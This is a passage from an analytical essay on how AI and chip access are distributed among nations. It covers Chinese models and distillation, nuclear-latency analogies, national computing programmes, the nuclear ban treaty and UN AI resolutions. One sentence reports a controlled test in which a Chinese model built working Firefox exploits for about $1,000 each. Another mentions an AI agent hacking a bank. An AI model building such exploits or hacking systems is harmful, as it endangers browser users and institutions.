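10^26 ÷ (81,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 3.1 million seconds, or 36 days

Huawei's less mature software would slow the run, but even at half speed it would take about ten weeks. The United States can support many more such runs at once, along with more experiments and customers.

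Better methods help followers too, though not enough to explain a three-month lag. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer with one-seventh of the leader's computing power would match today's best model in about 21 months (log 7 ÷ log 3 ≈ 1.8 years). Chinese developers lag by much less than that, so they must either be concentrating their chips on a few models or getting something from elsewhere.

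### The dispute over distillation

American officials think Chinese developers draw on American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for its investigation *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them, producing 10,750 examples in two languages to train one of Alibaba's models.

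Distillation weakens chip controls, because the most intensive computing happens in an American data centre and the Chinese developer can reuse the answers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none offered a way to measure how much each factor contributed.

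Kimi K3.1 Pro is a partial test of whether Chinese developers depend on distillation, because American companies had strengthened their defences against it before Moonshot announced the model in October. The Chinese columnist She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues that the model's progress disproves the idea that Chinese developers owe everything to distillation. The progress does count against the strongest version of that idea, but Moonshot could have collected answers from American models before the defences improved, and two months is too short to show what would happen if those answers stopped coming. A lasting block would be better evidence, since a developer that depended on them should fall steadily further behind.

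The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Distillation can keep a developer within a few months of the leaders, but it is a poor way to overtake them.

### A second supplier for other countries

The chip shortage hurts Chinese companies most visibly when they try to serve customers. Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its previous model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Krywko (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that publishing the weights let other organizations run the model on their own chips. Denial may therefore have given Chinese developers another reason to publish their models' weights, in addition to reasons such as winning users abroad.

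Countries that the United States excludes, or might exclude later, now have another source of good models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that at launch the model scored above Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot charged half as much for it as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5, and buyers can use the model without going through Moonshot's service. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do much of the paid programming work behind Anthropic's commercial success.

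A downloaded model would also keep working under an order like the one that shut off Fable 5 in June. A Canadian hospital running Kimi on its own machines would have been unaffected. American officials therefore have less leverage over such users, and withholding a closed model from friendly countries gives those countries a reason to try a Chinese one. Beijing can't recall downloaded weights either, though Moonshot could keep its next model private. Amazon's Ergo is an American alternative, about three months behind Kimi by Raschka's measure.

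The same supply reaches people both governments want to exclude. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 analyzed Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

Chinese models have not yet freed other countries from American chip controls. Running a large model for many users takes a lot of chips, and Huawei cannot make enough even for customers in China. A government in Brazil or Malaysia can download a Chinese model such as Kimi in an afternoon, but to offer it to the whole country it will probably need NVIDIA's chips, and may need the US government's permission to buy them.

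## Nuclear threshold states and national AI computing capacity

Japan could probably build a nuclear weapon within about a year, but it has chosen not to. It owns a uranium enrichment plant and tonnes of separated plutonium, both under inspection and both allowed by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Holdings like these give a country some protection if an ally fails it. Governments that worry about losing access to foreign AI are now paying for data centres at home, which they often describe as a similar safeguard.

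### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Nuclear latency means having the technology to build a bomb quickly without having built one, and hedging means keeping that option open on purpose. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again* (2003), described hedging as a strategy of staying between a few weeks and a few years away from a weapon, using the country's own technology. He was explaining why the dozens of nuclear powers expected in the 1960s never appeared, and part of his answer was that many governments had stopped within reach of a weapon or turned back.

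Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, define threshold states narrowly, as those that could have at least one nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build it. They use "latency" only for a capability that a country acquired unintentionally, as a by-product of other nuclear work. Most researchers use the word more broadly, because they can count a country's plants but cannot observe its intentions. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32 states that have at some time been able to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, but only 10 that have built weapons.

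The treaty leaves room for all this because it bans making nuclear weapons without defining at what point making one begins. A member can produce weapon-grade uranium under inspection without breaking the rules. According to Levite and Dalton, the treaty's negotiators understood this, and many believed that some governments would give up the bomb only if they could keep the option of building one in an emergency.

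### Deterrence, bargaining and attack

Matthew Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the first chapter of his 2024 book *Influence Without Arms*, describes three ways in which a country without a bomb might discourage an attack:

- **Proliferation:** it threatens to build a bomb if someone attacks. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that whether his country did so depended "least of all on Yugoslavia".
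- **Delayed attack:** it could build a bomb during a war and then use it. Fuhrmann's example is Japan in a long conflict with China or North Korea.
- **Doubt:** its enemy cannot be sure that it has no bomb already. American commanders had this worry about Iraq in 1991, but they attacked anyway.

A threat to build a bomb is more credible but less frightening than a threat to use one. It deters an attacker only when the attacker believes that the country will stay unarmed if left alone, and a government that seems to be racing for a bomb cannot convincingly promise that. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) argues that a country has the best chance of deterring attack this way when it can make fissile material, can reassure others that it is not determined to arm, and faces stakes high enough to make its threat credible. He thinks Japan, Germany and the Netherlands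 are particularly well placed.

The statistical evidence is mixed. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) used data on latent states from 1939 to 2012 and found that other countries were less likely to start military disputes with these states. Mehta and Whitlark (2017) found few such benefits. In his book, Fuhrmann reports that latency can deter and bring influence but can also set off conflicts and arms races. These studies have the same selection problem as research on the treaty itself, since many latent states are rich American allies that few countries would attack in any case.

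Sweden and Italy are clearer examples of countries winning concessions through nuclear latency. Levite and Dalton say that Sweden obtained American civilian nuclear cooperation and a tacit promise of protection while it was exploring a bomb in the 1950s. Italy drew Washington's attention to its joint weapon project with France and Germany, and later dropped out in return for a part in NATO's nuclear arrangements. Tristan Volpe argues in *Leveraging Latency* (2023) that such bargaining works best when a country has enough technology to make its threat to build a bomb credible, but not so much that its promise to stop is hard to believe.

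Latency can also provoke attack. In a 2010 study of attacks on nuclear programmes, Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that governments were most likely to attack, or consider attacking, when they had fought the other country before, when it was highly autocratic and when the two had very different foreign policies. All three conditions describe Israel's view of Iran, but only the first applies to the United States and Japan, whose war ended in 1945.

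### Japan and Iran

At the end of 2024 Japan owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium. Most of it was in Britain and France, and about 8.6 tonnes were in Japan. By the IAEA's measure of 8 kg, the domestic stock alone is:

8,600 ÷ 8 ≈ 1,075 significant quantities

Japan's plutonium comes from power reactors, which makes it difficult but not impossible to use in a bomb. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Japan could make a crude device within a year, and other estimates range from under six months to two years. Levite and Dalton find little public evidence of an active plan to build one, although the government is reviewing its long-standing principles against owning nuclear weapons, making them or allowing them into the country.

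Japan easily meets Fuhrmann's condition of reassurance. It accepts the Additional Protocol, the IAEA has concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material is in peaceful use, and the United States has consented to its reprocessing. But Japan's safety is poor evidence that latency deters, because American troops and a defence treaty also protect it.

Iran had the technology but had not reassured other states about its intentions. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Enriching natural uranium to that level means removing about 988 of every 1,000 atoms, and reaching 90% requires removing only about four more. Ali Akbar Salehi, the former head of Iran's atomic agency, had compared the country's position to having made a car's engine and gearbox separately.

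On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined the 12-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran*.

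In June 2026 the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions (AP, *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026). Fighting resumed about two weeks later. By November, Iran's security chief was insisting that the uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

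The inspectors now know much less than they did before the bombing. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), by mid-November Iran had not let them return to any of the bombed sites, and they did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The 440.9 kg figure still dates from the day the first attack began. On 23 November the chair of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said members were ready to urgently pass a law on leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the news site NEWSru.co.il.

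Iran's case suggests that a hostile state is in most danger when it is close to a bomb but does not yet have one. But Iran's nuclear program was not the attackers' only motive in 2026, since they also wanted to destroy missiles and called for new leaders in Tehran. Levite and Dalton expect some governments to conclude that the threshold is too dangerous and others to conclude that only a finished weapon is safe. They also see new interest in nuclear capability among American allies. Many South Korean politicians want nuclear latency, and Poland's president has called for a security strategy "based on nuclear potential".

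### Four national AI computing programmes

Governments have announced AI computing programmes of very different sizes. The figures below come from announcements in 2024 and 2025, and such plans are often delayed.

| Programme | Money | Chips | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union's "gigafactories" | €20 billion fund | About 100,000 at each of four or five sites | Probably NVIDIA, which supplied earlier EU machines |
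| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.25 billion over five years | More than 38,000 by late 2025 | Mostly NVIDIA, with some from AMD, Intel and others |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Up to $10 billion over five years in one Saudi venture with AMD | American approval for up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain | NVIDIA and AMD |
| South Korea | About $7 billion for AI of all kinds in the 2026 budget | More than 260,000 planned, at least 50,000 of them for the government | NVIDIA |

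All four depend on American-designed chips, most of them made in Taiwan. Europe's fastest supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, runs on about 24,000 NVIDIA processors. India rents chips to researchers and start-ups at a subsidised price but has no domestic substitute for them. South Korea has young chip design companies, such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI, but its large orders went to NVIDIA.

The Gulf states are the most exposed to American export controls, because American officials must license their purchases. Most of the chips in the preliminary Emirati deal were for American companies, so the Gulf states would also control less computing capacity than the announced totals. Most EU countries, India and South Korea did not need a licence for ordinary purchases in December 2026, but Washington can add countries to the list of those that do.

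### How far the likeness goes

Governments fund national AI computing programmes partly as a hedge against being refused chips in the future. A latent nuclear state, however, owns the means of production. Japan would still have its enrichment plant and plutonium if every foreign supplier left, but India would be unable to replace H100 chips that failed.

A better nuclear comparison is a country that owns reactors but imports the fuel. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, notes that Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity and that the United States will ban Russian enriched uranium from 2028. It says some countries are therefore considering enriching uranium at home in case supplies fail. The AI equivalent of domestic enrichment would be a domestic chip industry, which costs far more and takes much longer to build than a data centre.

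Time also treats the two assets differently. Plutonium-239 takes 24,000 years to lose half its atoms, and a bomb built from an old design still destroys a city. An AI chip is out of date within a few years. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year, a country that buys once and then stops will see its share fall to an eighth in three years:

share after three years = starting share × (1/2)³

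A country with ageing chips falls behind others in computing capacity, but the chips themselves may become more useful, because better methods let the same hardware run better models each year. A health ministry could therefore run a competent AI medical assistant on an ageing data centre for some time, while a cyber defence agency would need newer hardware to keep up with attackers who use newer models.

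A data centre built as insurance against a cut-off can serve banks and universities from its first day, which makes the insurance fairly cheap. Iran's 60% uranium, by contrast, alarmed people because it had no plausible civilian use. Since much of a government's spending on chips would make sense as ordinary industrial policy, that spending is weak evidence of how much it fears a cut-off.

National AI computing capacity differs most from nuclear threshold status in the bargaining power it provides. Sweden won concessions because the United States did not want it to have nuclear weapons. No great power would pay India to stop buying NVIDIA chips, and NVIDIA would like it to buy more. A modest national programme may keep services running in a crisis, but it gives the country nothing to trade for better access to chips.

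### Carnegie's four worlds

Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, written with two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that the best strategy for countries other than the United States and China depends on two things. One is how fast the best AI improves. The other is the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. Together they give four possible worlds:

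| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

If the gap between the best AI models and the rest is small, everyone can get good models, and countries compete on how well they use them. When progress is fast, countries that adapt slowly fall behind. If the gap is large, whoever has the best models can decide who else may use them. In the Chokepoint World scenario, one company or a few have systems that nobody can easily copy, the American lead in chips persists, and the US government has the means and a motive to restrict access. The Carnegie analysts see the June 2026 cut-off as an early sign of this scenario.

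Judging by public models, the world in December 2026 looked closer to Transform or Die, because progress was fast and the best open-weight model was only about three months behind. That could change quickly if developers found a way to stop distillation or kept their best models private.

The analysts recommend looking for a chokepoint, a part of the AI supply chain that the United States cannot easily replace. They think this would help in almost every future, most of all in dangerous ones. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines, and South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. China has already shown that the method can work. In October 2025 it announced tighter controls on rare earths, minerals that many electronics makers need. Within weeks, the United States agreed to suspend for a year a new export rule covering subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

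A chokepoint resembles nuclear latency more closely than a data centre does, because its owner can threaten something the other side fears and promise to hold back. It also shares latency's weakness, because threats that are too frequent or too broad push the customer to find another source. Smaller countries also have more to lose than China did. South Korea's memory makers would give up their best customers, and Washington could retaliate against ASML, which builds the light sources for its most advanced machines in California.

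### What national computing capacity buys

Critics of national computing programmes say they mostly shift dependence from American models to American chips. A government that owns its data centre still needs NVIDIA's software, spare parts and next generation of processors. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) holds that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice. Pooling resources helps with cost, which is the idea behind the EU's gigafactories, but a shared data centre that uses imported chips still depends on the same supplier.

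The criticism is too harsh about the short run, although it is right about the long run. A country with its own chips and downloaded models could withstand a cut-off like the one in June, and probably a few years of refused chip sales, though its equipment would gradually get worse. A country that rents computing from an American cloud company has no such protection, even if the data center is on its own soil.

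The value of national computing capacity depends on the gap between open and closed models. While the gap is small, a national data centre can run a model nearly as good as the best. If it becomes large, the data centre will have nothing comparable to run, because the owners of the most capable models will refuse to hand over the weights. National computing capacity is therefore least useful in Chokepoint World, where a country would most need protection from a cut-off.

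## Treaties and resolutions led by excluded states

Each member of the UN General Assembly has one vote, and none has a veto. Of the 193 members, 184 have no nuclear weapons, so they can win almost any vote if they stay together. But the Assembly can only make recommendations to governments, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. For sixty years, states without nuclear weapons have looked for ways to benefit from their numbers despite these limits. More recently, countries with few chips and no leading AI companies have started doing the same.

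### Nuclear-weapon-free zones

Latin American governments acted first, after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war over missiles in their region. Their Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons across Latin America and the Caribbean, opened for signature in 1967, a year before the NPT. *Latin America's Long Game* (Anduiza, 2026) notes that just over 20 countries signed at first and that every country in the region eventually ratified it. Countries in the South Pacific, South-East Asia, Africa and Central Asia signed similar treaties between 1985 and 2006.

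Members of a nuclear-weapon-free zone may not let another country station nuclear weapons on their soil, which the NPT allows. The zones also have protocols in which the nuclear-weapon states can promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members. These states have been most willing to accept zones that restricted them little. All five ratified the Latin American protocol, but none signed the South-East Asian one in its first 25 years, partly because that zone includes waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, where their submarines travel.

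### From the humanitarian conferences to a treaty

States without nuclear weapons also sought a legal ruling. In December 1994 the General Assembly voted by 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be legal. In 1996 the judges answered that it would generally break the laws of war, but they could not decide whether it would be legal for a state whose survival was at stake. They agreed unanimously that Article VI of the NPT, which commits parties to negotiate on disarmament, also requires them to conclude those negotiations. The opinion was advisory, and no such negotiations followed.

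The next attempt shifted the discussion to what a nuclear explosion does to people. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on the subject in Oslo in March 2013, Nayarit in February 2014 and Vienna in December 2014. Governments with nuclear arsenals can claim to know best about deterrence, but the Red Cross knows more than they do about burns, fallout and overwhelmed hospitals. The Norwegian chair concluded in Oslo that probably no state or international body could cope with the immediate emergency. The United States and Britain attended the Vienna conference, which Austria ended by pledging to work for a legal ban, and 127 states eventually endorsed the pledge.

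The organizers of the nuclear ban treaty had a precedent in the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which a group of governments wrote without the United States, Russia or China. They also chose to work through the UN General Assembly because it can open negotiations by a vote, while a single government can block agreement at an NPT review conference.

Opposition to a treaty banning nuclear weapons grew as the plan became more definite. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 135 to 12 in October 2015 to set up a working group on disarmament, and 123 to 38 a year later to start negotiating a ban. Five nuclear-armed states voted against the negotiations and three abstained. North Korea voted in favour, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the talks.

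On 7 July 2017 the negotiators adopted the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. Nearly all the treaty's opponents were absent, so the vote overstates how widely states agreed. The Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, insisted on a vote and voted no. It objected that the treaty conflicted with its NATO duties, contained terms nobody could verify, and might undermine the NPT, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted*. Singapore abstained because the others had not accepted provisions it wanted. The same day, the United States, Britain and France announced that they did not intend ever to join, according to the American Society of International Law.

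### What the ban treaty requires

The United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* took effect on 22 January 2021, 90 days after the fiftieth ratification. Every member makes the same promises, with no separate class for nuclear-armed states. Members may not develop, test, make, own, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let anyone station them on their territory. They also may not "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do these things, which makes it hard for a member to rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for its defence.

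A nuclear-armed state can join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons before or after destroying its weapons. If it joins before, it must immediately take them out of operation and, within 60 days, submit a plan for destroying them. In 2022 the members set a ten-year limit for the destruction and gave any country hosting another state's nuclear weapons 90 days to have them removed. The treaty leaves members to choose inspectors for the destruction later, and they have not needed any yet.

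Like the NPT, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a cutoff date, the day of its adoption in 2017, but it places stricter requirements on states that had nuclear weapons, not looser ones. A state that had them after that date must accept inspections thorough enough to look for hidden material as well as check declared material. Other members need only the basic inspections that the NPT already requires, plus any stricter ones they had accepted before the ban took effect. Withdrawal takes 12 months, compared with three for the NPT, and a member at war when the 12 months end remains bound until the war is over.

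Members must also help people harmed by nuclear use or testing and clean up contaminated land. This duty falls first on the country where the victims live, so Kazakhstan has to care for people harmed by Soviet tests. Under the treaty, states that carried out tests should help, but none of them has joined.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) had 75 members when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, and another 26 states had signed without ratifying, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). No nuclear-armed state has joined, nor has any of the 33 "umbrella" states, which rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) finds that about three-quarters of the opposition to the treaty is in Europe, where only Austria, Ireland, Malta, San Marino and the Holy See are members.

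### Stigma, law, banks and allies

Few supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons expected the nuclear powers to sign it. Supporters hoped to stigmatize nuclear weapons, strengthen the law against them, and put pressure on the banks and allies that the nuclear powers depend on. It makes sense to judge the treaty by those aims, though it has not met them especially well.

The best evidence of stigma comes from 2022. In June the treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats, after Russia had issued several over Ukraine. In November the leaders of the G20, which includes six nuclear-armed countries, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Supporters give the treaty some credit for that wording, but Russia's threats would have alarmed the G20 governments even without the treaty. Since then the trend has been bad. In the Arms Control Association's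 *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), Libby Flatoff, a sympathetic critic, lists new threats of use, talk of renewed testing and rapidly rising spending on nuclear weapons. At the 2026 conference she said that the treaty had reinforced norms but had "not put adequate pressure" on the nuclear powers.

The treaty adds legal obligations mostly for states that had already given up nuclear weapons, banning them from using the weapons, hosting them or helping others with them. Supporters would like these bans to become customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Customary law generally does not bind a state that objected persistently while a rule was forming. To prevent the bans from becoming customary law, the five recognized nuclear powers put an objection on record in 2018. Their *P5 Joint Statement on the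 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* rejects any claim that the ban contributes to such law.

Pressure on investors seemed to be working until recently. PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), two campaign groups, count the banks, pension funds and other institutions that finance companies making nuclear weapons. In February 2025 they reported a 23% fall since the treaty took effect, according to Salisbury CND's *At Great Cost* (2025). That left 260 institutions, so there must have been about 338 before:

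260 ÷ (1 − 0.23) ≈ 338

The next count, PAX and ICAN's *Investing in the Arms Race*, published in April 2026, found 301 investors. The companies had regained about half of the investors they had lost. The value of investors' shares and bonds also rose by more than $195 billion, to $709 billion, partly because share prices in the arms industry went up. PAX and ICAN had credited the treaty with the earlier fall in the number of investors. But the treaty gained members throughout, so the reversal suggests that investors care more about governments' demand for weapons than about the treaty.

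Allies of nuclear-armed states have been the hardest to persuade to join the ban treaty. Germany and Norway, both in NATO, sent observers to the members' first two meetings but not to the third, in 2025. With Russia at war in Europe and American protection less certain, European governments have moved closer to nuclear weapons. Persuading them was always going to be difficult, because joining would require them to give up their ally's protection first, with no other protection in its place.

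### Does the ban weaken the NPT?

In their 2018 statement, the five nuclear powers said that the ban "contradicts, and risks undermining, the NPT". They worry partly that a government might "forum shop", leaving the NPT for the ban treaty to escape NPT inspections. They also say that the ban fails to address why states want nuclear weapons, does nothing to build trust and divides the countries that have to cooperate on disarmament.

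Supporters reply that every member of the ban treaty also belongs to the NPT, whose Article VI calls for this sort of measure. The ban treaty's preamble describes the NPT as the "cornerstone" of disarmament and non-proliferation. Ireland and Thailand have led the members' work on how the two treaties can support each other.

The ban treaty's supporters have the stronger argument about inspections. A government that moved from the NPT to the ban treaty would still face the same basic inspections, give up the same weapons and need longer to leave. The negotiators missed an opportunity to make the stricter inspections of the Additional Protocol compulsory, but the NPT does not require them either. The last three NPT review conferences broke down over divisions about the Middle East, Ukraine and Iran, none of which the ban treaty caused. But the nuclear powers predicted in 2018 that the ban would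 not eliminate a single weapon, and so far they have been right.

The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration and nine decisions, all adopted by consensus. The declaration attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that members agreed on an international mechanism to help victims but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, which in 2023 they had hoped to start by 2025. Members can reach consensus more easily because no nuclear-armed state has joined, but they have more trouble raising money because most of the richest countries haven't joined either.

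### The General Assembly resolutions on AI

China began the dispute over access to technology in December 2021 with a General Assembly resolution on the peaceful uses of technology in general. The resolution repeated the Non-Aligned Movement's long-standing complaint about supplier clubs. Fewer than half of the UN's members voted for it, and the United States and most of its allies voted against it because they saw it as an attack on export controls. The later texts, on non-military AI, were much less divisive.

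| Text | Who led it | What it asks for | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 76/234 (December 2021) | China | An end to restrictions on peaceful technology that conflict with states' obligations | A report by the UN Secretary-General on governments' views |
| Resolution 78/265 (March 2024) | United States | Safe and trustworthy AI, and help for poorer countries to use it, with technology transfer on mutually agreed terms | Nothing binding on governments |
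| Resolution 78/311 (July 2024) | China | Training, infrastructure and other help for developing countries, and business conditions that do not discriminate | Nothing binding on governments |
| Resolution 79/325 (August 2025) | Spain and Costa Rica, which ran the negotiations | Scientific advice and regular talks open to every country | The UN has to run a panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
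| World AI Cooperation Organization (proposed July 2025) | China | A new international body, probably based in Shanghai | Nothing, unless states sign an agreement to found it |

The Assembly adopted all three later resolutions without a vote. They were easy to agree to because they required nothing of states. The United States led the first resolution of 2024 and supported the second, which called for non-discriminatory business conditions. In January 2025 it published the diffusion rule, which set national caps on AI chips. This broke no promise, because "mutually agreed terms" leave the owner of a technology free to refuse.

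Resolution 79/325 did more than the others because it created a panel of experts, which the General Assembly can do under its authority over the UN's own institutions. The Assembly can't make the United States license chip exports. The experts serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The United States had let the resolution pass, but in February 2026 it and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the experts, whom the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2.

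The first Global Dialogue took place in July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The Dialogue helps these countries even though it makes no decisions, because a small government that has never heard the leading developers questioned is badly placed to negotiate with them.

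China is only partly an excluded state. American rules deny it the best chips, which gives it a reason to campaign against "discriminatory" controls, but its companies make the best open-weight models and it has export controls of its own. A cooperation body in Shanghai would help poorer countries get AI and help China win customers and friends. The American AI Exports programme would do the same for the United States, and a country that needs computing power may not mind that its supplier wants something in return.

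### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. About 150 participants were expected, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, with some participants joining online. The organizers kept military AI off the agenda and did not plan a negotiated text, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

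Guterres called on governments to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks. He wanted it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, with help for countries that cannot do this alone. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use it to build their own safety institutions. Gill quoted a World Bank figure that shows the need, which is that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six. With a framework, low-income countries would know what to test for, but they would still need people to do the testing, and a developer could still refuse them access to its model.

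The summit's Call to Action asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed giving every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips. None of these calls obliges anybody to pay. Pooling would spread the cost, as with the EU's gigafactories, but somebody would still have to sell these countries the chips. Under the rule that had taken effect four days before the summit, a South American pool housed in Brazil would need American permission for its chips unless an American company bought them.

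In a brief published the day before the summit, the UN's scientific panel found that frontier models are not the only route to AI capacity. Countries can spend less by using existing services, adapting open-weight models to local needs, or building small systems for particular tasks. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel thought investment was scarcest in data, though good data is also what a country can reuse most. If a Caribbean health ministry wants a model that understands patients who speak Creole, a modest open model trained on local recordings may serve it better than the most advanced American one.

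The panel's advice suits health and education ministries better than cyber defence agencies. It also depends on companies, mostly Chinese and American, continuing to publish good models, which no resolution requires.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, instead wanted governments to have a "kill switch" to cut off an AI company's models in an emergency, and said this had to be "a condition of the sale". In June the American government had cut off foreign users of two models without asking them. Mottley wanted buyers to be able to cut off models themselves. She also agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados.

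### Giving up the technology or sharing it

The AI resolutions call for the countries and companies that lead in AI to share it. This makes them closer to Article IV of the NPT, which promises help with peaceful nuclear energy, than to the ban treaty, which calls for the nuclear powers to give up their weapons. Most governments think nuclear weapons make everyone less safe, whoever owns them. Hardly any think that about AI in general, and many worry more about having too little access to it.

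The AI resolutions are much easier to pass than a ban on nuclear weapons. The United States and China each sponsored one, whereas no nuclear power attended the talks on the nuclear ban treaty. A government can also claim to comply with a call to share AI by offering training courses or a few thousand chips, but a state that destroys half its warheads is still a nuclear power.

Asking for a share also leaves the excluded states in a weaker moral and practical position than the members of the nuclear ban. Those members can refuse to have anything to do with nuclear weapons, and campaigners can shame banks for financing them. The excluded states cannot stigmatize AI in the same way while asking for more of it. The nearest AI equivalent of the nuclear ban is the campaign against autonomous weapons that choose their own human targets, which Guterres again supported in Bridgetown. Norway and Finland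 have also called for keeping frontier models under control, with the support of 32 states and the European Commission by late November.

Buyers of AI have some leverage that the nuclear ban's members lack, because AI companies want their business. In a video message to the summit, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept a set of security principles before they can sell in a market. The European Union is large enough to enforce such a condition, but Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, is not. To get Mottley's kill switch, many small countries would probably have to demand it together and turn away any company that refused.

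## The case for and against unequal access to AI

Most countries without leading AI companies want access to the technology, and the few countries with such companies decide largely on their own how much access to give. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on how dangerous AI would be if everyone had it and on what powerful states owe weaker ones.

### Few holders are safer than many

Joseph Nye, a political scientist who had helped run nonproliferation policy under President Carter, defended the nuclear treaty in *NPT: The Logic of Inequality* (1985). He argued that a government can reasonably accept a lower status if equality would make nuclear war more likely, since its own people would suffer in that war too. Hedley Bull argued more generally in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that states need a basic order before they can pursue justice, though he did not think order should always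 take priority.

Bull also warned that great powers can manage the world only while enough other states accept their role. He advised them not to spell out their privileges, because states like to regard one another as equals. The 2025 diffusion rule, with its published list of 18 favoured countries, did the opposite. (His advice has a cost, since an unspoken ranking is harder to contest.)

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply the same reasoning to AI. They fear that a small group could use it to make a pathogen or attack a power grid, and they want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would apply for a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Inspectors would check the chips in a building against the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would record between visits. The chips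 could also be designed to need regular coded permission to keep running, and to connect only to chips on an approved list.

They want to exclude terrorists and "small pariah states". They reject an American attempt to monopolize advanced AI, because China would detect the project and sabotage it. They also doubt that AI companies could protect model weights from a superpower's spies without driving out the foreign researchers they depend on. Their argument therefore supports tracking chips everywhere, but gives little support for capping chip exports to Poland or India.

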